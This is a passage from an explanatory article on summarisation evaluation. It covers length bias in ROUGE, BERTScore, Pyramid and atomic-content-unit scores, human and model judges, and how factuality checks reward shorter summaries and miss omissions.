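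Their correction divides each system's F1 by the random program's F1 at the same length. This changed the rankings of systems that shorten the text they select. The table shows eight of the 16 systems, with their ranks among all 16 in brackets.

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | F1 ÷ random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 (1) | 1.52 (2) |
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 (2) | 1.54 (1) |
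| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 (3) | 1.38 (6) |
| Latent extractive, then compressed | 43 | 0.362 (joint 13) | 1.47 (3) |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 (4) | 1.35 (11) |
| First three sentences, then compressed | 56 | 0.377 (joint 8) | 1.38 (7) |
| TextRank, limit of 70 | 71 | 0.363 (12) | 1.26 (15) |
| TextRank, limit of 50 | 50 | 0.345 (15) | 1.33 (13) |

The latent extractive system selects sentences, and its compressed version then shortens them. Compression lowers the system's raw F1 by nearly five points and its rank by ten places. After the correction, the compressed version ranks third and the full-sentence version sixth. The bottom-up systems hold the first two places with or without the correction, so their lead does not come from length. After their small trial with human raters, Sun and colleagues suggested a similar correction for human scores.

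These systems are no longer current, and the correction has its own weakness. When a system's summary and the random program's are the same length, their F1 scores have the same denominator. Dividing one score by the other therefore gives the ratio of their matches, which is also the ratio of their precisions. If sentences picked at random from the inspection report matched the reference 30% of the time, A would score 0.50 ÷ 0.30, or 1.67, and B would score 0.83 ÷ 0.30, or 2.78.

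Random text matches slightly more often when it is shorter, but its match rate would have to be two-thirds higher at 12 words than at 60 for A to score above B again. The equality explains why the correction favours short summaries, though it is only approximate for averages over thousands of articles. The effect may be tolerable among systems that write 43 to 85 words. Training a system on the corrected score would largely reward precision, and could produce summaries like B.

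### Overlap in meaning

ROUGE gives no credit for "banister" where the reference has "handrail". BERTScore (2019) addresses this by comparing embeddings, as Foland's metric does, but BERTScore uses a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word in context, rather than one for the whole text.

The program then finds the best partner for each word:

- precision = the average, over the words of the summary, of the similarity to the closest word in the reference
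- recall = the average, over the words of the reference, of the similarity to the closest word in the summary

F1 combines precision and recall as usual. "Handrail" and "banister" now count as a near match, and no word counts as a complete mismatch, because every word has a closest match in the other text.

As with ROUGE, cutting a word from a summary can raise BERTScore's precision. It does so if the word's highest similarity to any reference word is below the summary's current average, assuming that the embeddings of the remaining words stay the same. Recall can't rise under that assumption, because each reference word has fewer summary words to match. Under both metrics, cutting a sentence about a fact that the reference omits is likely to raise precision.

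Using embeddings does not by itself remove the effect of length. Sun and colleagues took the opening of each news article at different lengths and measured its similarity to the reference with five kinds of embedding, each representing the whole text. For all five, similarity rose with length up to 100 words, then levelled off or, in one case, fell slightly.

*SMART* (Amplayo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that ROUGE's agreement with human ratings dropped sharply once summaries exceeded a certain length. Its own metric compares whole sentences, matching each sentence of the summary to the closest one in the reference. It does the same with the source and keeps the higher of the two scores, so a summary can get some credit for source content missing from the reference. The evidence comes from news summaries by 16 systems current between 2017 and 2019.

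### Separating length from quality

Longer summaries might score higher because they are better or because the metrics favour length. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tried to separate these explanations for 14 metrics, including several versions of ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. They had three neural models summarise news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They then sorted the results into 100 groups by source length and reference length, and compared longer summaries with shorter ones within each group. The longer summaries scored higher on most metrics.

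Next they shuffled the summaries, so that each was scored against the reference for a different source. A summary of a football match might be compared with the reference for an article about a bank. It can't be a good summary of the bank article, so any remaining link between length and score should come from the metric. The trend weakened for many of the metrics but did not disappear.

Guo and Vosoughi ranked the shuffled summaries from shortest to longest and estimated how much scores changed when each summary moved up the ranking by a tenth. On a 100-point scale, ROUGE-1 rose by an average of 0.46 points for news, 0.86 for how-to guides and 0.30 for Reddit posts. Moving from the shortest tenth to the longest takes nine such steps, which add up to about four points for news. The effect on news was close to zero for ROUGE-3 and ROUGE-4, probably because unrelated texts hardly ever share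 three or four words in a row.

BERTScore instead fell as shuffled summaries got longer, by 0.42 points per step on news and by more than a point on each of the other two collections. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that longer text dilutes the meaning that BERTScore compares. For unshuffled summaries, BERTScore rose slightly with length on news and how-to guides but fell by 1.10 points on Reddit posts. Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore may therefore exchange a bias towards long summaries for one towards short summaries, depending on the material.

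Their correction asks what a summary would have scored at the length of its reference. A statistical model called a Bayesian network learns the usual score for each combination of system, source length, reference length and summary length. If s is the actual score, ŝ_g the score predicted at the summary's own length and ŝ_r the score predicted at the reference's length, then:

adjusted score = s − α × s × (ŝ_g − ŝ_r) ÷ ŝ_g

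The factor α sets how much of the predicted difference to remove. At α = 1, the correction removes all of it. Guo and Vosoughi make α adjustable because longer summaries may deserve part of their advantage.

A full correction would be risky, as the inspection report shows. Suppose again that ordinary text matches the reference 30% of the time at any length. The predicted F1 is then 0.33 at A's length, 0.12 at B's, and 0.30 at the reference's. With α = 1, the adjusted scores equal the summaries' precisions, 0.50 for A and 0.83 for B. With α = 1/4, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.45, so A stays ahead. A trained network would make different predictions, but the correction would still raise shorter text's score relative to longer text's wherever the shorter text has a lower predicted score.

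Guo and Vosoughi tested the correction on 14 systems that had human ratings. They compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With α = 1/4, the best setting, τ improved by about 0.1 on average. Two metrics designed for translation improved most: chrF, which counts runs of letters, rose from 0.34 to 0.62, and METEOR rose from 0.30 to 0.61.

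The results were less encouraging for the most common metrics. BERTScore's agreement with human ratings stayed at 0.27, while ROUGE-1's fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Dividing by a random program's score, as Sun and colleagues had proposed, lowered ROUGE-1's agreement to 0.25 and reduced agreement for four other metrics. These differences are small for so few systems. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so the fall from 0.36 to 0.30 corresponds to about three pairs switching order. Guo and Vosoughi also picked the best α using the same human ratings, which probably makes the average gain look larger than it would on new systems.

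The human raters judged coherence, meaning how well the sentences fit together. A summary can be coherent and still omit the blocked fire exit, so closer agreement with these ratings does not show that the corrected scores are better at detecting missing facts. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the bias exists than that the correction works.

### Does ROUGE still work for language models?

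ROUGE has stayed in use longer than the systems in these experiments. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent summarisation papers from three computational linguistics conferences and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. It then tested how much the results depend on who wrote the reference.

It used three collections in which several people had summarised the same documents. The first has 11 reference summaries for each of 100 news articles, the second has five for each of 48 documents in 12 genres, and the third has four for most of its 489 news articles. The tested summaries came from older neural systems and four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not directly cover current models.

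The researchers first scored the human summaries against each other. Their average ROUGE-L was only between 25 and 29 out of 100, although evaluators treat each of these texts as a model answer. In the news collection with 11 references, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average. Scores for the older systems and language models together spanned less than 20 points, and scores for the language models alone spanned much less. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored human and machine summaries against slightly different sets of references, but a language model's score may depend more on the choice of reference than on what the model wrote.

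To find out whether this affects rankings, the researchers drew references at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per document, ROUGE and BLEU produced rankings that agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs were closer to opposite than to identical. On the news collection, ROUGE needed between five and ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one, when each summary received its best score against any reference. Averaging the scores over the references instead made ROUGE more stable.

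BERTScore was unstable across the 12 genres, while METEOR and BLEURT, a metric trained on human judgements, were more stable. All metrics gave fairly stable rankings for the third collection, but its references average only about 12 words, and the researchers suspect that the stability is an artefact of such short texts. The genre results compare four systems, so one pair swapping ranks changes them a lot.

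Human-written references vary in length as well as wording, and the arithmetic of F1 suggests that length alone could change a ranking. Summary B would score higher than A against a 12-word reference but lower against a 50-word one. If an evaluator uses both references and keeps each summary's best score, B wins by 0.83 to 0.545, because it only has to resemble the shorter reference. *References Matter* does not separate the effect of length from that of wording, so it does not show how much of the instability comes from length.

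A stable ranking could still be wrong, so the study also compared the scores with human ratings. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated human and machine summaries of the 48 documents for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. For individual language-model summaries, the metrics correlated little or not at all with these ratings, and using more references did not help. Correlations were higher for the older systems, whose summaries differed more in quality, and there extra references did improve agreement.

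The students generally rated the language models' summaries at least as highly as the human ones. On coherence, for instance, Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the human writers averaged 4.54, although GPT-4o was slightly below them at 4.42. This undermines the assumption behind overlap scores that a summary is better the closer it is to the reference. If a model includes an important fact that the human writer missed, most of the added words won't match the reference, and removing them may raise the summary's ROUGE score.

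When only one reference is available, as is usual, *References Matter* recommends using metrics based on trained models or metrics that need no reference instead of ROUGE. An evaluator who keeps ROUGE can reduce the problem by collecting several references and comparing summaries of equal length. Neither step makes the score sensitive to a key fact that every reference omits.

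## What do human and model judges reward, and do they notice what is missing?

A judge can compare a summary with the source, so a fact that every reference summary omits can still affect the score. Researchers test ROUGE and other automatic scores against human judgements, and they increasingly use language models as a cheaper substitute for human judges. Whether a judge notices an omission depends on what the judge is asked, and on whether and how carefully the judge has read the source.

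### Rating scales

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, set out a procedure that many later studies follow. They took 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, each with summaries by 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts, all of whom had written about summarisation, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another to form a whole
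- consistency: whether the source supports every statement
- fluency: whether each sentence is grammatical and well formed
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content

The scales for coherence, consistency and fluency don't measure omissions, so Summary B, the single sentence about the blocked fire exit, could get 5 on all three. Even if a rater gave it 1 for relevance, its average would be 4.0. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* averages experts' ratings across these four scales, and the summaries written by GPT-2 average only 3.57.

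Relevance scores may not reflect an omission either. Fabbri and colleagues told raters that a summary should include only important information, and that they should penalise repetition and excess. The definition doesn't tell raters to penalise omissions. B contains nothing unimportant, so a rater who followed the wording closely could give it 5 for relevance as well.

The experts also found it hard to agree on relevance. Their overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.41 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered the ones that differed widely, but they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

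The crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. One system summarised a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, and wrote that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4, not far below the 3.8 they gave an accurate summary of the same story. Raters who overlook such an absurd statement are also unlikely to notice when a summary leaves information out.

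*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summary evaluation in several languages, reports that agreement on these four scales was close to zero in the team's earlier experiments. The team therefore kept only coherence and consistency, which made the ratings more reliable but removed the only scale on which a summary could lose points for leaving something out.

### The Pyramid method

Instead of asking for an overall impression, an evaluator can have people list the facts first and then check which of them a summary contains. The DUC evaluations did this with a single human summary as the list, and the scores were erratic. Human-written summaries sometimes scored as low as 0.1 and machine-written ones as high as 0.5. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed using several human summaries instead. Their Pyramid method has four steps:

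1. Several people each summarise the same documents.
2. An annotator divides their summaries into content units, pieces of information no longer than a clause, and groups different wordings of the same information together.
3. The annotator gives each unit a weight equal to the number of human summaries that contain it.
4. The annotator marks which units the system's summary contains and adds up their weights.

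In one example, four people summarised news about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three mentioned that the indictment was in 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3. The method is called the pyramid because usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe two ways to turn the total into a score. If D is the total weight of the units in the system's summary, then:

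- original score = D ÷ the highest total weight possible with X units
- modified score = D ÷ the highest total weight possible with Xₐ units

X is the number of units in the system's summary, including any that no human writer mentioned, which have a weight of 0. Xₐ is the average number of units in the human summaries.

Suppose four people summarise the inspection report. All four mention the fire exit and one other key fact, three mention each of the next two, and two mention the fifth. Four minor facts appear in one summary each. That makes 20 mentions, or an average of five facts per summary.

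Summary A contains the first four key facts, one of those minor facts and an unsupported claim, so its D is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 15. The six heaviest units add up to 17, so A's original score is 15/17, or 0.88. B has one unit, which has the maximum weight of 4, so its original score is 1.00. The modified score divides both summaries' totals by 16, the combined weight of the five heaviest units, giving A 0.94 and B 0.25.

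The original score therefore behaves like precision, and an omission doesn't lower it unless the summary uses the space for something less important. Omissions do lower the modified score, which behaves like recall. In the 2005 DUC evaluation, Nenkova and colleagues found that the modified score distinguished better between systems, was less sensitive to annotation errors and agreed more closely with other human judgements. It also takes less work, because annotators can ignore anything in the summary that no human writer mentioned. For the same reason, A's unsupported claim does not lower its modified score, and neither would any amount of padding.

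The penalty for omitting a fact depends on how many of the human reference summaries include it. Nenkova and Passonneau scored a human summary of news about Philippine Airlines at 0.76 using a pyramid built from three other summaries, and at 0.52 using one built from nine. The summary left out four facts, including the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific, which had fairly low weights in the smaller pyramid and high weights in the larger one. Nenkova and Passonneau conclude that a stable score needs at least five human summaries for each set of documents.

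### Atomic content units

Writing five summaries per source is expensive. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, use one reference summary and no weights. The researchers divide the reference into atomic content units, each stating a single fact with just enough context to make sense. Crowd workers then decide whether the system's summary contains each unit, answering only yes or no. If c is the length of the summary in words and r is the length of the reference, the scores are:

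- plain score = units found in the summary ÷ units in the reference
- normalised score = plain score × e^(min(0, (1 − c/r)/α))

The plain score is a form of recall, so it falls when a summary omits any fact in the reference, but not when it omits a fact that the reference also lacks. Adding text never lowers the score, so Liu and colleagues multiply it by a length penalty that applies only to summaries longer than the reference, unlike BLEU's, which applies to shorter output.

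A smaller α makes the penalty stronger. Liu and colleagues set α so that the normalised score did not correlate with length in their data. The table assumes that the 50-word reference for the inspection report contains all five key facts and that α is 2.

| Summary | Original pyramid | Modified pyramid | Plain unit score | Normalised unit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
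| B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these settings, cutting the minor fact and the unsupported claim from A, 20 words in total, raises its normalised score from 0.72 to 0.80. Cutting a ten-word key fact instead would lower it to 0.60. If α were below about 0.70, the length penalty on A would be strong enough that cutting the key fact would raise the score. Once a summary is as short as its reference, cutting more words can't raise the normalised score at any α.

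The simpler task makes people more consistent. Agreement among Liu and colleagues' crowd workers was 0.76, compared with 0.49 among those in *SummEval*. The researchers collected about 22,000 judgements of whole summaries this way, covering news articles and chat conversations.

The unit scores also showed a difference between two systems with nearly equal ROUGE-1 F1 scores, GSum at 45.5 and GLOBAL at 45.2. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words, about 40% longer than GLOBAL's 56, and contained 44% of the reference's units on average, compared with 36% for GLOBAL. After normalisation, the unit scores were also close, at 34.9 and 34.1. A reader who needs the facts might choose GSum, and one with little time might choose GLOBAL, but neither could tell which to choose from the F1 scores. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

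### Do people rate longer summaries higher?

Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on a seven-point scale. Average summary length ranged from 31 to 79 words, depending on the system. Across the six systems, length correlated at 0.96 with informativeness, which the researchers defined as how well the summary captures the article's key points.

A longer summary usually contains more of the key points, so this judgement could be correct. It's also possible that the more skilled systems happened to write more. Sun and colleagues ran a second test to separate length from skill, using a program that copies an article's opening sentences up to a word limit. They gave each summary to three workers, along with a reference, and told them to assume that the reference captured every key point.

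| Word limit | Actual average length | Informativeness | Verbosity (higher = less verbose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness ratings rose by more than a point, even though the program did not get better at choosing sentences. The workers were probably right to rate the longer summaries as more informative, because each one contains everything in the shorter ones. But the verbosity rating, which should have counted against extra text, showed no clear pattern. A developer who relied on these ratings would have a reason to lengthen summaries and almost none to shorten them.

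Sun and colleagues also asked how much additional information a reader could find in the article after reading the summary, which is close to a direct test for omissions. The six systems' average ratings ranged from 4.32 to 4.58, with higher ratings meaning that more was missing. The system that wrote 31 words got the highest rating, and the one that wrote 79 got the lowest. The ratings were therefore in the right order at the extremes, but they differed by only about a quarter of a point, even though one system's summaries were less than half as long as the other's.

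Correcting human ratings for length can favour brevity too much, as it can with ROUGE. Sun and colleagues divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating of the sentence-copying program at the same length. The system with 31-word summaries had the lowest raw rating of the six, 2.96, but the highest corrected rating. To calculate that corrected rating, they had to extrapolate the program's ratings below 38 words, the shortest average length they had tested.

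Instructions may change how much length affects ratings. In *SummEval*, where Fabbri and colleagues told the experts to penalise excess, a system's average length correlated with its relevance rating at only 0.16 on Kendall's τ. The correlation with consistency was 0.43, probably because systems that copied whole sentences wrote longer summaries and made fewer errors. These figures do not contradict the 0.96, because they come from different systems and a different kind of correlation, but they suggest that a preference for longer text is not inevitable.

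### Why omissions are hard to see

Someone who reads only summary B learns that the fire exit is blocked but can't know about the other four problems. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". A rater can therefore notice the omission only by checking the source.

Liu and colleagues tested whether showing raters the source article changes their ratings. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 5 in two tasks. In one, they saw only the summary and rated how much they liked it. In the other, they also saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. Across 12 systems, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93. Summary length correlated at 0.83 with the ratings made without the article and at 0.88 with those made with it.

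People who had access to the article therefore ranked the systems almost as if they had never read it. Other results make it unlikely that this happened because the most pleasing summaries also covered the most. Ratings made with the article correlated slightly negatively (−0.09) with the normalised unit score. Among four workers examined individually, a worker's rating of a summary with the article correlated better with the same worker's rating without it (0.40) than with other workers' ratings of the same summary with the article (0.19).

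The workers' preferences depended on more than length. Summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, and BART, an older system, both averaged about 70 words, but the workers rated GPT-3's higher, both with the article and without it. They were not rewarding coverage of the reference, since GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the reference's units and BART's contained 37%. Some of that gap may reflect important facts that the references lacked, since the workers liked the references least of all.

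Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Is Human Scoring the Best Criteria for Summary Evaluation?*, suggest that raters may miss what a summary leaves out because, after reading it, they carefully check only the parts of the source that resemble it. A summary that covers one paragraph well would then look good, however important the other paragraphs were.

Vasilyev and Bohannon's evidence comes from an automatic score called BLANC, which hides words in the source and measures how much the summary helps a language model guess them. They changed it to use only the source sentences for which the summary helped most, so it ignored whatever the summary left out. The changed score correlated better with the experts' ratings in *SummEval*, even though ignoring omissions should make it a worse measure of quality. The correlation rose further when the selected sentences had to be next to one another.

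This evidence is indirect, because Vasilyev and Bohannon did not observe any raters. The result is less surprising for coherence and fluency, which hardly depend on the source, and for consistency, which a rater should check against the passages that resemble the summary. For relevance, where ignoring the rest of the source would be a mistake, Vasilyev and Bohannon say that using a few separate sentences may not be very different from using the whole text. The experiment is consistent with raters overlooking omissions but can't establish how often they do. High agreement between raters would not rule out this habit, since they may all share it.

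Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had put there to mislead them. A critique such as "the summary does not mention the gas leak on page two" gives the rater a specific omission to check, but the rater still depends on the model to find it.

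### How researchers prompt model judges

Researchers often give a language model the same instructions they would give a human rater. The prompt contains the source, the summary and a definition of the scale, and the model replies with a number. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), rating all 1,600 summaries from *SummEval* cost about $3.20, and the paper estimates that human raters would have cost 10 to 20 times as much.

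Small differences in how relevance is defined determine whether an omission should lower the score. *SummEval* defined relevance as including only important information. The ChatGPT prompt tells the model to consider whether "all and only the important aspects are contained in the summary". *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) defines it as "the selection of important content from the source". Summary B satisfies the first definition and fails the second, and the third could be read either way. All three papers call the result relevance, so two published relevance scores may measure different things.

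In G-Eval, a widely used method from 2023, the model first reasons about how to apply the criterion and then fills in a form with its score. In earlier tests, its scores had agreed well with the ratings in *SummEval*. Liu and colleagues asked it to score recall and compared the results with scores based on their atomic content units. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval ranked systems about as well as ROUGE-1 did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 against 0.79 on news articles. For individual summaries, however, its agreement with the unit scores was only 0.27, while ROUGE-1's was 0.47. The tests used versions of the models from March 2023. A judge can therefore match people's ratings and still be a poor guide to how many facts a particular summary contains.

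### Length and other biases in model judges

Like the crowd workers, many model judges prefer longer text. Statistical length control is meant to correct for this preference after the judging. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline, does this with a regression that estimates how the judge's choices depend on the chatbot, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then reports how often each chatbot would be expected to win if both answers were the same length.

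This works well if the extra length is padding, but like the length corrections for ROUGE, it can also remove an advantage that longer answers deserve. If a developer applied the same correction to summaries A and B, "A at B's length" would be a 12-word summary, which could hardly contain four key facts. Length control also doesn't correct other biases.

*Blind to the Human Touch* looked for such biases while holding length at about 100 words. Nine models, all small by current standards (1 to 12 billion parameters), read an article and chose the better of two summaries, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models saw each pair in both orders and made over 94,000 judgements in total. They rarely chose the human summary, and all but one chose the machine's summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one.

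When the two summaries were very similar, many judges chose by position. Larger models tended to pick the second summary, and smaller ones the first. Part of the preference for machine-written text may be deserved. The experts in *SummEval* gave the human-written references for CNN/DailyMail an average relevance score of 3.77, compared with 4.14 for the first three sentences of the article. The study of these judges does not include the human ratings needed to determine how much of the preference is bias.

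The same paper cites studies in which adding a short phrase such as "informative" or "solution:" to a text swayed a judge. Some model judges have also given high marks to answers with no content. A prompt that defines relevance carefully therefore doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the text's content.

### Scoring by likelihood

BARTScore and GPTScore use a language model without asking it for a verdict. They measure how probable the model considers the summary, given the source:

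score = Σ wₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for the summary's token at position t, given the source and the tokens before it, and wₜ is that token's weight. If every weight is 1, each additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If the weights turn the sum into an average, extra text raises the score whenever its tokens are easier to predict than the existing ones.

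This may be why most versions of the two in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* favoured longer summaries. Sentences copied from the source are easy to predict, and a long summary has room for more of them. The exceptions were versions tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A model tuned on these has learned that a summary usually ends after one sentence, so it probably gives a second sentence a low probability.

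Training data can also change how the score relates to relevance. When the researchers scored summaries with a small BART model tuned on XSum, the correlation with the experts' relevance ratings was −0.17. With the same model tuned on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are longer, it was 0.07. Both correlations are too weak to be useful, and the sample was small. Length had a stronger effect when the evaluators compared summaries with the source than when they used a reference.

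A fact missing from the summary has no tokens, so it adds no term to the sum. Summary B could get a high average likelihood because its one sentence is easy to predict from the report. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tries to address this by changing a fact in the source and measuring how much the summary's likelihood changes. The likelihood should change less if the summary omits that fact.

### Do current judges penalise omissions?

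The most direct recent evidence comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight model-judge setups on clinical notes written by AI. The researchers added, altered or removed information in the notes, then measured how well each judge distinguished the damaged version from the original. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The eight set-ups scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered information, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The worst result came from a judge that answered yes or no to whether a note was faithful to its source, which is unsurprising because an entirely faithful note can still leave something out.

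The best set-up is more informative, because its prompt did mention completeness. It also asked for a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and combined eight samples of the judge's answer. Together, these features raised performance on omissions only to 0.63, well below the weakest set-up's performance on added or altered information, so asking about completeness is necessary but not enough.

The best judge did somewhat better on serious omissions, scoring 0.68 for critical facts and 0.57 for peripheral ones. Whether any trace of the fact remained mattered more. The judge scored 0.69 when the researchers removed a fact completely, but 0.53 when the note had originally stated the fact twice and they removed only one of the statements. The second case is arguably not much of an omission, since a reader could still find the fact. But even with complete removal, the judge was much closer to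 guessing than it was for most of the errors present in the note.

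## How do factuality checks work, and why does saying less raise the score?

The model judges in the clinical experiment detected added or altered facts much better than missing ones. Factuality checks attempt only the easier task, testing whether the source, or outside evidence such as Wikipedia, supports the claims in a summary. Most score only the claims a summary makes, so they don't penalize it for omitting a fact, and omitting a doubtful one can raise its score.

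### Four kinds of check

An entailment model reads two passages and estimates how likely the second is to be true if the first is. SummaC, a method from 2022, applies such a model to every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. In its simplest version, it keeps the highest value for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ e(source sentence j, summary sentence i)

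N is the number of summary sentences and e is the model's estimate. The table shows invented values for three sentences from the inspection report and a two-sentence summary.

| Source sentence | "The fire exit is blocked." | "The lift failed its test." |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture is blocking the fire exit. | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| The lift passed its annual test. | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A handrail on the third floor has come off. | 0.01 | 0.02 |
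| Highest value | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The summary scores 0.50. Deleting the false sentence about the lift would correctly raise the score to 0.97. Omitting the handrail doesn't affect the score, because the program looks for a match for every summary sentence but not for every source sentence.

Keeping the highest value makes sense because a claim needs support in only one place. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared ways of combining scores on eight collections of long documents. When a checker read the source in parts, keeping the highest value agreed best with human labels on average. But a true sentence that combines facts from two places can get a low score. AlignScore (2023) compares the summary with longer chunks of the source, which gives each sentence more context.

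In question-answering checks such as QAFactEval, a program picks out phrases in the summary, and a model writes a question that each phrase answers. Another model answers the questions from the source, and the program compares those answers with the original phrases. If a summary puts the broken handrail on the fourth floor, one question might be "On which floor has a handrail come off?" The answer from the source is the third floor, which reveals the error. If the summary doesn't mention the handrail, the model writes no question about it. QuestEval, a related method, also writes questions from the source and tests whether they can be answered from the summary, so it can detect some omissions.

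Claim-by-claim checks first split the text into short statements. Min and colleagues introduced one such check, FActScore, in 2023 for biographies written by language models. It has a model list the atomic facts in a text, each containing one piece of information, and compare each with Wikipedia. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported, and a system's score is the average over all the texts it wrote. For summaries, the claims are compared with the source instead of Wikipedia, and factual precision is the same as the claim precision used earlier.

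The result depends on where the checker looks for evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention this, so FActScore counted it as an error. On 786 claims from biographies, FActScore's verdicts matched those of human checkers 70% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues' own method, which also searches the web, matched them 89% of the time. The human checkers could use the whole internet, so part of the gap comes from a difference in evidence rather than judgement. Splitting a text into claims can also remove context that a claim needs. For example, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" cannot be checked without knowing which film it means.

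Finally, a model judge can mark the whole summary as "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the source. This avoids the problems of splitting, but readers can't tell from a single verdict whether the summary made one claim or twenty.

### One unsupported claim fails the summary

Many evaluations count a summary as a failure if any part of it lacks support. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of human-checked summaries, gives each summary the worst label that a reviewer assigned to any part of it. A public leaderboard run by the AI company Vectara ranks models by the share of their summaries that contain unsupported information.

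Suppose each claim has a probability p of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with n claims then passes with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per claim, a summary with 3 claims passes 94% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. To reach 94%, the longer summary would need about 99.7% accuracy per claim, which is less than a sixth of the error rate.

A less accurate system can therefore rank higher by writing less. A system that gets 90% of its claims right and makes one claim per summary passes 90% of the time, while one that gets 98% right and makes six claims per summary passes about 89% of the time.

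The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's biographies and found that an error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but found no significant link between claims further apart. When errors cluster, they fall in fewer texts, so long texts pass more often than the formula predicts, though the difference would probably be small with links this weak.

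Mistakes by the checker have the same effect. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, all supported, but the checker rejects 2% of supported claims. If a single rejection fails the summary, it will fail about a third of the time. An all-or-nothing score can therefore penalise longer summaries even when they contain no errors.

### Keeping only the safest claims

Average precision does not have this problem. If every claim is 98% likely to be correct, the expected precision is 98% whether the summary makes 3 claims or 20. But claims are rarely equally likely to be correct, so a system can raise its average by making only the safest ones.

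Suppose a system could make 20 claims about a source. Five are 99% likely to be correct, five 97%, five 90% and five 80%. The table shows what happens as the system adds them in that order.

| Claims made | Expected supported claims | Expected precision | Chance that all are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 14.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 18.30 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

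Making all 20 claims gives the reader over 13 more correct facts than making five, but lowers both scores. Cutting a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to be correct than the summary's average claim. Unless all the claims are equally likely to be correct, at least one is below average, so a system can keep raising its expected precision by cutting claims until only those most likely to be correct remain.

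Zhao and colleagues found a version of this in practice. They asked GPT-4o for two separate answers, one with 400 words on a person's early life and one with 400 words on their career. They then asked for answers covering both topics, with 200 words on each, and combined two of these to match the total length. Precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. With less space for each topic, the model seems to have included facts it had higher confidence in, without being told to be selective.

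Averaging precision over texts gives a system another way to raise its score by saying less. Suppose it writes one safe, supported claim about a difficult report and 20 claims about an easier one, 16 of which are supported. Its average precision is (1.00 + 0.80) ÷ 2, or 0.90, although only 17 of its 21 claims, or 81%, are supported. The single claim counts as much as the other 20 together, so a system gains most by saying little on the texts where it is least reliable.

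### Are later claims less accurate?

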